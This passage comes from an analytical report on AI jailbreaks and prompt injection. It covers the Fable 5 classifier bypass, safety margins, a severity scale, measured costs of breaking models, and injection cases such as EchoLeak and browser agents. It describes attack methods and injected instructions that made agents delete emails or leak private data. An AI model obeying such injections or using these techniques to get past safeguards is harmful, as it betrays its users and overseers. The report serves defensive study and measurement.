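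Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that these particular outputs were harmless, but weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers used known and planted flaws that less capable models could also find. An attacker could try the same approach on code with a flaw that only Fable 5 could spot, and the comparison does not show whether that would have worked. Moussouris's argument makes the problem harder, because an unusually capable model asked to repair a program might reveal a very well-hidden flaw while doing exactly what a defender wanted.

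The government published no evidence that the bypass gave access to anything dangerous. Nolan relays a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. Herrera and Nolan cite an account that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls even before the launch. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. So the jailbreak may have triggered the controls without being the only reason for them.

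The controls also denied defenders access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban covered security teams in allied countries and that the organisations allowed back on 26 June were all American.

### What the patch changed

Anthropic's new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but the company has not published the test behind that figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much the testers varied their requests or whether they adapted them to the new classifier. Anthropic expects the answers in the few cases that got through to be too vague to help an attacker. It also reports that testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

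The patch does little to stop an attacker who wants the exact results in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws. The patch matters only if the technique could also have made Fable 5 do something that weaker models cannot.

In the 18 days between the controls and the patch's announcement, Anthropic had to do more than retrain a classifier. It also had to review Amazon's evidence, work out an agreement with the government and let officials test the result. The 18 days therefore do not measure how fast Anthropic can retrain a classifier, which Sangfor does in about a day. Fable 5 was offline throughout, which prevented attackers from using the bypass on it but also left everyone else without the model.

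### How the safety margin works

Many requests about software security are "dual use", meaning they could help either a defender or an attacker. Anthropic sorts them into four categories.

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing code to exploit a flaw, or finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block |
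| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, or repairing a known flaw | Allow |

A classifier cannot separate these categories perfectly, so Anthropic sets it to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this range of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

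The margin makes weak jailbreaks less useful. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for danger and blocks any that score 70 or more, and truly harmful requests normally score at least 80 (these numbers are invented). A jailbreak that lowers each score by 15 points would get some harmful requests through, because a request that should score 80 would score 65.

If the company lowers the threshold to 50, the same jailbreak still gets requests past the classifier, but only those that would normally score below 65. None of these is harmful, so an attacker gains little. A stronger jailbreak that took 35 points off every score would let some harmful requests through. A wide margin therefore protects best against narrow or weak jailbreaks, and a universal jailbreak can still defeat it.

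The argument also assumes that answers to requests inside the margin stay harmless when someone combines them. Attackers have already beaten Constitutional Classifiers by splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces. Each piece could fall inside the margin, or outside the blocked zone altogether, and the combined answers could still be dangerous.

Anthropic places Amazon's bypass inside the margin. That fits most of what the researchers obtained, because finding flaws that other models can also find is low-risk dual use. It fits the one exploit demonstration less well, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk. Anthropic would presumably reply that weaker models could write the same code. It would then be judging the bypass by how much it helped an attacker, whereas its classifiers have to sort requests by type.

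### Who pays for the margin

In the invented example, every request that scores between 50 and 70 is now blocked, even when nobody is attacking the model. On Fable 5, people who send such requests usually get an answer from the weaker model instead of a refusal. This is milder than a block, but they don't get an answer from the model they chose.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate might be much higher for a security engineer than for someone planning a holiday. Security workers complained on launch day that they could not get Fable 5 to do basic defensive tasks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

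The July patch flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to fix the bypass would weaken the model for defence, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she argues that the patch did so. She expects the organisations that most need the help to be harmed most, because few of them will qualify for the less restricted Mythos 5. Large companies in Project Glasswing can use Mythos 5, and attackers can turn to foreign or open-weight models.

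Her criticism would be easier to assess if Anthropic had published how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks. A rise from 1% to 1.1% of coding requests would be worth accepting for a real improvement in security, but a rise to 10% would be much harder to justify, especially since the bypass produced only results other models could match.

Customers also lose some privacy, because Anthropic keeps their Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic acknowledges that this policy has damaged its goodwill with customers.

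### Loosening the biology filters

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards restricted biologists the most, because Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company believed the model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic could have waited for a more precise classifier, but that would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

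On 7 August, about two months after launch, Anthropic replaced the classifier with a retrained version. Staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier to match.

In Anthropic's tests, the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model than the old one did. People could now ask Fable 5 to explain laboratory results or symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for much of their research.

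A company can reduce a classifier's false positives by raising its threshold, which shrinks the margin and lets weaker jailbreaks succeed, or by training it to distinguish harmless from harmful requests more accurately, which need not weaken protection. Anthropic attributes the change partly to better discrimination, but its diagram also shows the boundary moving towards the dangerous requests. The company checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but gave no figures for how many it missed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change weakened protection.

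Anthropic took a similar approach to cybersecurity in the next version, Fable 5.1. It kept a wide margin on the classifiers because the model was more capable, but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The classifiers still triggered more often than those on Opus 5.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

During the June dispute, neither side could cite an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before a company should withdraw a model. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

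An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a provisional level.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output speeds up even experts, beyond what existing tools allow | Existing tools can already do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on only one flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | Someone with little skill can turn it into an attack in one or two tries | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
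| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it confidential |

Assessors can raise the provisional level but cannot lower it. They can raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has produced one exceptionally dangerous result or could be combined with another known jailbreak.

Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the assessment and puts the jailbreak at CJS-0. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious at that time, when the example assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same output would rate CJS-0.

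A jailbreak that still works perfectly can therefore lose its severity without a patch, once other tools provide the same capabilities. The scale is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a low rating doesn't mean the output is harmless. If one company releases a highly capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every comparable model become less severe on this scale, even though attackers as a whole are better equipped than before.

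Publicity can instead raise a jailbreak's overall level, even though the model has not changed. If a trusted researcher finds a jailbreak through months of specialist work and keeps it confidential, it scores zero for discoverability. Once the researcher publishes it, it gets the full score. The increase makes sense before there is a patch.

The scale would not have settled the argument over Amazon's bypass. On Anthropic's evidence, the capability gain was zero, so the rating would have been CJS-0 however many people knew the technique. An assessor who believed the bypass could expose flaws that only Fable 5 could find would have scored all four axes. By then, Anthropic and Moussouris had publicly outlined the technique, which could have raised its discoverability score.

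*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the Washington think tank CNAS published while Fable 5 was still offline, proposes a similar assessment with different axes. On one axis, "diffusion", a published ready-made prompt rates higher than a published technique alone, since anyone can copy a prompt. Another axis is whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out by itself.

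CNAS also proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on models from other companies. This would have been useful in June, when the main evidence that weaker models could match Fable 5's results came from Anthropic, which wanted to put Fable 5 back on sale.

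## Hours and dollars needed to break successive models

On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak gets a lower score if it takes months of specialist work to find. Two organisations have tried to measure that work. The British institute that built the automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers records how long its experts take to break a model. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, adds up what it spends on queries. If companies learn from published attacks, both figures should rise from one model to the next.

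### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two unnamed leading models released six months apart. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers about the misuse of biology. This took 10 minutes on the first model, because a publicly known attack still worked, and the model answered 98% of the harmful requests. The second model took more than seven hours and required a new, complex attack, which succeeded 89% of the time.

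The institute describes this as a 40-fold increase in effort, but the two times measure different kinds of work. The expert broke the first model by finding and applying someone else's attack, and the 10 minutes don't include the time its inventor spent. No such attack was used on the second model, so the expert had to invent one. The gap shows how much time a published attack saves while it still works. It probably overstates how much stronger the second model's safeguards were, since inventing an attack on the first model might also have taken longer than 10 minutes.

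Each model also has only one recorded time, so luck could have made a large difference. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, calls hours a "pretty rough metric". The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. It did not check whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

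### Which models and subjects are better protected

The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, but the time varied widely even among recent models.

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies' models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Open-weight and well-defended closed models | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

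Companies have built extra filters for biological weapons, which can be strict because such requests have few harmless uses. People post jailbreaks of a new model on social media soon after its maker has described it as robust, perhaps partly because they are asking about subjects that the extra filters don't cover.

Davies recalls that some people once expected models to get better at resisting jailbreaks just by becoming more intelligent. The institute checked this with data from a public contest, comparing each model's score on a test of difficult science questions with how often it withstood attacks. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for example if it understands a code that the weaker model monitoring it does not.

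The UK AI Security Institute attributes the improvement to companies' work on safety training, monitoring and fast repairs. The contest data don't measure that work, so they cannot confirm this. The comparison between kinds of request is better evidence, because the model's intelligence is the same in each case. The same model took 30 times as long to break on the subject that companies have worked hardest to protect.

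### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The institute later tested the safeguards that OpenAI built to stop GPT-5.5 from helping hackers. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model carried out many steps by itself. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

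Six hours is slightly less than the seven hours of 2025, but the earlier test was about biology, so the drop doesn't show that progress had stopped. If the non-biological requests that took 10 minutes included hacking, six hours would be a large improvement.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute tested the safeguards in several rounds before launch, and OpenAI improved them after each set of findings. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some allowed long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and they did not seem to make the model less capable.

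By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported, which doesn't mean that all of them had stopped working. The institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI makes a stronger claim about the findings of four private red teams, all of which it says it dealt with before launch.

OpenAI also ran an automated search, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. With OpenAI's blocking switched off, the best jailbreak from this search let Sol complete 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, almost the same share as without a jailbreak. With blocking on, Sol completed 10%, and after further patches it completed none.

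The length of the tasks probably helped the defence, because each task could involve hundreds of steps and the jailbreak had to get past the safeguards throughout. If an attack had an independent 99% chance of getting past them at each step, it would complete a 200-step task only 13% of the time. The same safeguards are much less of an obstacle to an attacker who needs a single answer.

On deliberately difficult test cases, OpenAI's monitoring caught 81% of the high-risk hacking material, compared with 95% of the biological and chemical material. OpenAI later reported that the model itself had improved. In the company's own tests of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

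### FAR.AI's recombined techniques

FAR.AI tested whether attackers could break current models without inventing new techniques. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, it collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some wrap the harmful request in a story or a document. Others give the model a persona, encode the text or ask for more detail after the first answer. The 67 building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

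FAR.AI rewrote the public prompts because it expected companies to have patched the exact texts. Its results therefore apply to the published techniques, not their original wording. It tested 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-team member.

The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive weapons, as well as hacking. Half were technical questions with no stated motive, and half were openly harmful. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of the five domains. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it if fewer than four succeeded.

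| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Cost per jailbreak by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 (estimate) |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%. The expert had not tailored the combinations to either model.

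Grok 4.5, the newest version, was not clearly safer than its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to break as Grok 4.3, or easier.

One combination can also stop working on a model that is still vulnerable to many others. In September 2025 a safety researcher noticed that a prompt written to generate examples of misbehaving AI agents could serve as a universal jailbreak. All its components were already public. After two or three hours of adjustment it worked reliably on one model, then worked on three of four leading models without further changes. The researcher reported it to companies and withheld the text. In later tests it failed on Anthropic's newer models and almost always failed on Grok 4.5, which hundreds of FAR.AI's combinations could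 break.

### How FAR.AI puts a price on a jailbreak

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is what FAR.AI spent on random combinations against it, divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten slight variations on the same idea are worth little more than one. FAR.AI therefore made a second estimate for each domain:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

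The estimate assumes that the attacker tries combinations in random order, each on eight requests. If at least four succeed, the attacker makes about a hundred attempts to confirm that the combination is universal. Otherwise the attacker moves on to the next combination. FAR.AI raises the estimate if many of the successful combinations are near-duplicates, because the attacker then has fewer distinct attacks that work.

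With this method, a jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any model. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested", but the full results contradict this.

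An attacker who skipped the quick check on eight requests would pay roughly five to eleven times as much as one who ran it. For a hacking jailbreak on Grok 4.5, FAR.AI reports spending an average of $24 per jailbreak found. It puts the price at $206 for an attacker who runs the check and $954 for one who skips it. The order of the four models stays the same under all of FAR.AI's assumptions, even though the prices vary widely, so the prices are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

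The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound, because FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations and none worked. If more than about 0.3% of combinations worked, there would be less than a 5% chance of that result. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that an attacker would need at least 330 tries on average, though a lucky attacker could succeed on the first.

This bound depends on FAR.AI's effort as well as the model's strength. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 combinations without success, the bound would have been about ten times as high, but the model would have been no safer. FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 for biology on Grok and Gemini, so the figure doesn't show which of the unbroken models is strongest.

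Errors in grading may have hidden some jailbreaks. FAR.AI used three automated graders and checked them against human judgements of 600 replies. The graders counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If they missed a third of the successes from every attack, a biology jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to pass. They probably miss fewer of the full answers that the best attacks produce, since ten biology jailbreaks passed on Grok 4.3. Still, finding no jailbreaks is weaker evidence of safety in biology than in hacking, where the graders missed 11% of successes.

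### Why the two tests of GPT-5.6 disagree

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's combinations in mid-July, days after OpenAI reported that outside experts broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round. FAR.AI used only static attacks. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says it deliberately did not run the hardest possible test.

The British institute's experts could use adaptive attacks. OpenAI also showed them the exact wording of its rules, the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and how the classifiers labeled each attempt. Ordinary attackers see none of this. An expert with this information can tell which part of an attack triggered the block and change only that part.

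Before FAR.AI's test, OpenAI had spent more than a month patching what its testers found, so some of FAR.AI's combinations might have worked on an earlier version.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, although the institute's experts had needed only six hours to find one. OpenAI seems to have made its models resistant to published techniques and simple combinations of them, but not to new techniques that experts invent.

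### Repeating the same prompt

Attackers can also repeat a prompt that a model has refused. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, measured this with a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients remain free of a disease. Topol sent 60 harmful prompts to three small open-weight models, repeating each one word for word until it worked or had failed ten times. The study measures time in attempts, not hours or days.

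If n is the number of prompts that have not yet worked before a given attempt, and d is the number that work on that attempt, the share still failing after t attempts is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

| Model | Prompts still failing after 5 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 97% | 93% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 92% | 90% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% |

On Phi-3 Mini, 43% of the prompts worked within five attempts, but only about 16% of the remaining ones worked in the next five. A simple explanation is that the easier prompts worked early, which left mostly difficult ones for the later attempts. Topol suggests instead that the model's safeguards weaken during the early attempts, but every attempt began a new conversation, so earlier attempts could not have weakened them.

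Survival analysis could improve the measurement of hours as well. If several experts attacked the same model and one gave up after 20 hours, researchers could count that attempt as evidence that a jailbreak can take more than 20 hours, instead of leaving it out. The method could also help estimate half-lives in calendar time, because it can include jailbreaks that still work when a study ends. Topol's experiment measures neither hours nor half-lives, because the prompts and models stayed the same throughout.

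### How the attacker changes the price

The institute's hours leave out the money its experts spent on queries, and FAR.AI's dollar figures leave out the work of building its tools. That work can be substantial. The institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers, for example, cost about $330 in queries, far less than FAR.AI's $14,200 for Claude Fable 5, but took months to develop. FAR.AI's formula also leaves out the cost of replacing banned accounts, although someone who sent hundreds of failed requests about weapons would probably lose several.

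Attackers also improve between tests. Davies says the institute's team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. If breaking a model takes six hours in two successive years, the safeguards may therefore have become much stronger, because the team was more skilled the second time. A fixed set of attacks like FAR.AI's avoids this problem, but the cost of breaking a model with it can rise simply because companies have trained their models on those techniques.

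How much protection a model gets from taking longer to jailbreak depends on how quickly the company patches each jailbreak. Suppose the company does so 24 hours after the attacker starts using it, and the attacker then begins looking for another. If the search takes seven hours, the attacker has a working jailbreak for 24 of every 31 hours, or 77% of the time. If it takes 70 hours, the share falls to 26%. An attacker who looks for the next jailbreak while the current one still works could avoid most of these gaps, and anyone who gets a finished jailbreak from someone else doesn't need to search.

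## Prompt injection against assistants and browsers: instances patched, the weakness still there

Banning accounts does little to stop prompt injection, because the account usually belongs to the victim rather than the attacker. Prompt injection has been publicly known since September 2022. Companies have since stopped many individual attacks, and some newer models follow far fewer injected instructions, but the underlying weakness remains.

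### From a translation trick to hidden text on websites

In September 2022 Riley Goodside, who experimented with GPT-3 prompts, showed that if the model was asked to translate text containing a command, it might follow the command instead of translating it. Willison named the problem "prompt injection", after SQL injection, in a blog post on 12 September.

In these early examples, the attacker typed the command directly into the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could instead leave the command on a web page and wait for someone else's assistant to read it. Such attacks became more dangerous as companies connected assistants to email, private files and web browsers.

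Attackers now try indirect prompt injection on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. The hidden text doesn't show that any agent paid.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

SQL injection is an encouraging precedent. David C writes that these attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after people first described them. Years of data leaks then led to safer defaults, and the attacks are now rare.

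He doubts that prompt injection will be fixed the way SQL injection was. Parameterised queries enforce a distinction between commands and data that databases already make and language models don't. Developers can label untrusted text, or train the model to give the user's instructions priority, but the labels are just more tokens, and the training only makes the model less likely to obey instructions in the untrusted text.

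Developers can't simply tell the model to ignore every instruction in an email either, because a user may want it to act on some of them, such as a colleague's request for slides. The same request from a stranger could be an attack. The model has to infer what the user would want, and it can get this wrong.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to reduce the likelihood and damage of an attack, and not to use a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

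His argument rules out the kind of guarantee that parameterised queries give, but not a model that makes the mistake so rarely that most users could accept the risk. The measured success rates therefore matter.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. It searches for relevant material and puts what it finds into the model's prompt along with the question. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about an attack on Copilot that they called EchoLeak.

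The attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, the instructions could make it send the attacker private material from the same prompt, without the employee clicking on anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, meaning the material available to the model as it answered.

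Microsoft already had defences against such attacks. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, reports that the email got past several of them in turn, including a classifier meant to detect prompt injections and a filter that removes links.

Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, about four months after the report, and Aim Labs published the attack on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Microsoft said that no attacker had obtained customers' data this way, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

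EchoLeak had therefore stopped working before the public learned of it. During the four months before the patch, customers' safety depended largely on nobody else finding the same attack.

The conditions that made EchoLeak possible remained after the patch. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. These attacks recur wherever a system has private data, reads text from an attacker and can send data out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Copilot still needs to read both incoming email and private files to be useful. A patch can block one way of sending data out, but an attacker who finds another can try again.

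### Claude's browser agent, 2025 to 2026

A browser agent is a model that reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. Any page it reads can contain an injection, and the agent can act on it in many ways. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded against several versions of Anthropic's browser agent, as published by Anthropic.

| Published | Test | Model | Without safeguards | With the newest safeguards |
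|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 test cases | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | 100 attempts per environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| November 2025 | Same | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | 129 environments, 10 attempts each | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Same | Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| By September 2026 | 110 environments, 10 attempts each | Claude Fable 5 | 6.0% | 0.09% |
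| By September 2026 | Same | Claude Opus 5 | 2.1% | 0% |
| By September 2026 | Same | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.6% | 0% |

Anthropic changed the test each time, so only rows from the same test are comparable. The 31.5% for Opus 4.8 does not mean it was easier to attack than the 2025 models.

In the August pilot, success rates fell furthest for attacks that Anthropic had specifically prepared for. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes an email that posed as a message from the user's employer and asked for emails to be deleted. Claude deleted them at first, but with the new safeguards it recognised the message as suspicious. The safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0% on a set of four browser-specific attack types, but only halved it over the full set of 123 cases.

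By November, Anthropic was also training Claude on simulated web pages containing injections and rewarding it for refusing to follow them. Better classifiers scanned pages for hidden commands. On Sonnet 4.5, the original safeguards reduced the attack success rate only from 13.8% to 10.8%, while the new ones reduced it to 1.9%. Since the model was the same, the better safeguards account for the difference.

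The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 came from the model itself. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that the attack success rate in tests without any safeguards fell from 31.5% to 3.7%.

The zeros in the table come from tests with "auto mode", which combines two safeguards. One looks for injected instructions in incoming material, and the other checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks those that look dangerous. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that the rate reaches zero only with auto mode on.

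Even with auto mode, zero successes in 129 environments doesn't rule out a low success rate. If attacks like these could succeed in about 2.3% of environments, a test of this size would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. The later test was also static, because Anthropic's testers developed its attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and replayed them on newer ones. An attacker who could study auto mode might do better.

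Outside researchers were still breaking AI agents in July. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four teams did so in four different ways within ten days, and that Claude for Chrome was among their targets.

### The same models against a stronger attacker

Anthropic's tests of coding agents show how much a success rate depends on the attacker. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It then built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic published results for both. The "detector" in the table is the safeguard that scans incoming material, and all results are for models that reason before answering.

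| Model | Earlier attacker, no detector | Stronger attacker, no detector | Stronger attacker, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

The first column alone makes Opus 5 look nearly safe. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker's advantage unrealistic, because it trained on the same scenarios it later attacked. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. Still, the low rates in the first test were partly due to the attacker's limitations.

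The results for Fable 5.1 also showed that a safeguard against misuse was sending users to a model more open to prompt injection. Fable 5.1's classifiers pass requests that look like hacking to the older Opus 4.8, and many of the coding scenarios triggered them. All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came from responses by Opus 4.8, and none from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests may have been easier to resist, though, because the classifiers had already diverted the ones that looked most like hacking.

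### OpenAI's Atlas browser

OpenAI has published less about how well its defences work. Fortune (2025) reported that users posted examples of successful injections soon after the company launched its Atlas browser in October 2025.

OpenAI finds new injections with an automated attacker that learns from its successes and failures. The company continually retrains the browser's model against the best version of this attacker, prioritizing attacks that still work. ITPro reports that OpenAI calls this its "rapid response loop".

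eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a demonstration in which an attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter. After the December 2025 update, the agent noticed the injection and warned the user. The demonstration shows that OpenAI stopped one attack, but the company would not say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections overall, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

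Six months later, the security company LayerX tricked Atlas and other AI browsers into leaking login details (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*).

Gray Swan's tests of the models behind such products suggest that progress has been uneven. In figures that Anthropic published in July 2026, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 20.8% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 20.0% against the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% against Anthropic's Opus 5. The tests covered coding, tool use and computer control rather than Atlas itself, and Anthropic had an interest in the comparison.

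After Gray Swan added new scenarios and attacks, the rate rose to 4.8% for Opus 5 and was 1.0% for Fable 5.1. The rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company, was 9.2%.

### A 1% success rate and a hundred attempts

In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that a success rate of about 1% "still represents meaningful risk". If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

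1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the risk from 100 attempts below 1%, a developer would need a success rate of about 0.01% per attempt.

But attempts are rarely independent, and measured results are usually lower than the formula predicts. The next table compares the measured and predicted results, using figures from Anthropic's reports and, for Opus 4.6, from VentureBeat.

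| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a computer | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's test | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |

The formula overestimates success over repeated attempts because some environments are much easier to attack than others. In the July browser test without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. If every attempt had had the same chance, about 31% of the environments would have had at least one success in ten attempts. Only 11 of the 129 (8.5%) did, and in those 11 about four in ten attempts succeeded. Repeating the same attack may therefore gain little in a well-protected environment but work within a few tries in a vulnerable one. However, an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than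 the formula predicts.

Attackers can also send one injection to many people. If it succeeds against 1% of assistants, an email to 1,000 people would compromise ten of their assistants on average. At 0.08%, the rate for Opus 4.8 with auto mode, a million emails would compromise 800. A company might notice the same text arriving in so many inboxes and block it, but it would be less likely to notice an email written for a single victim.

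### Limiting the damage with CaMeL

David C recommends using ordinary program code to limit what a successful injection can do. He cites *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google and ETH Zurich by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, as one of the first major publications on this approach. The paper describes a system called CaMeL.

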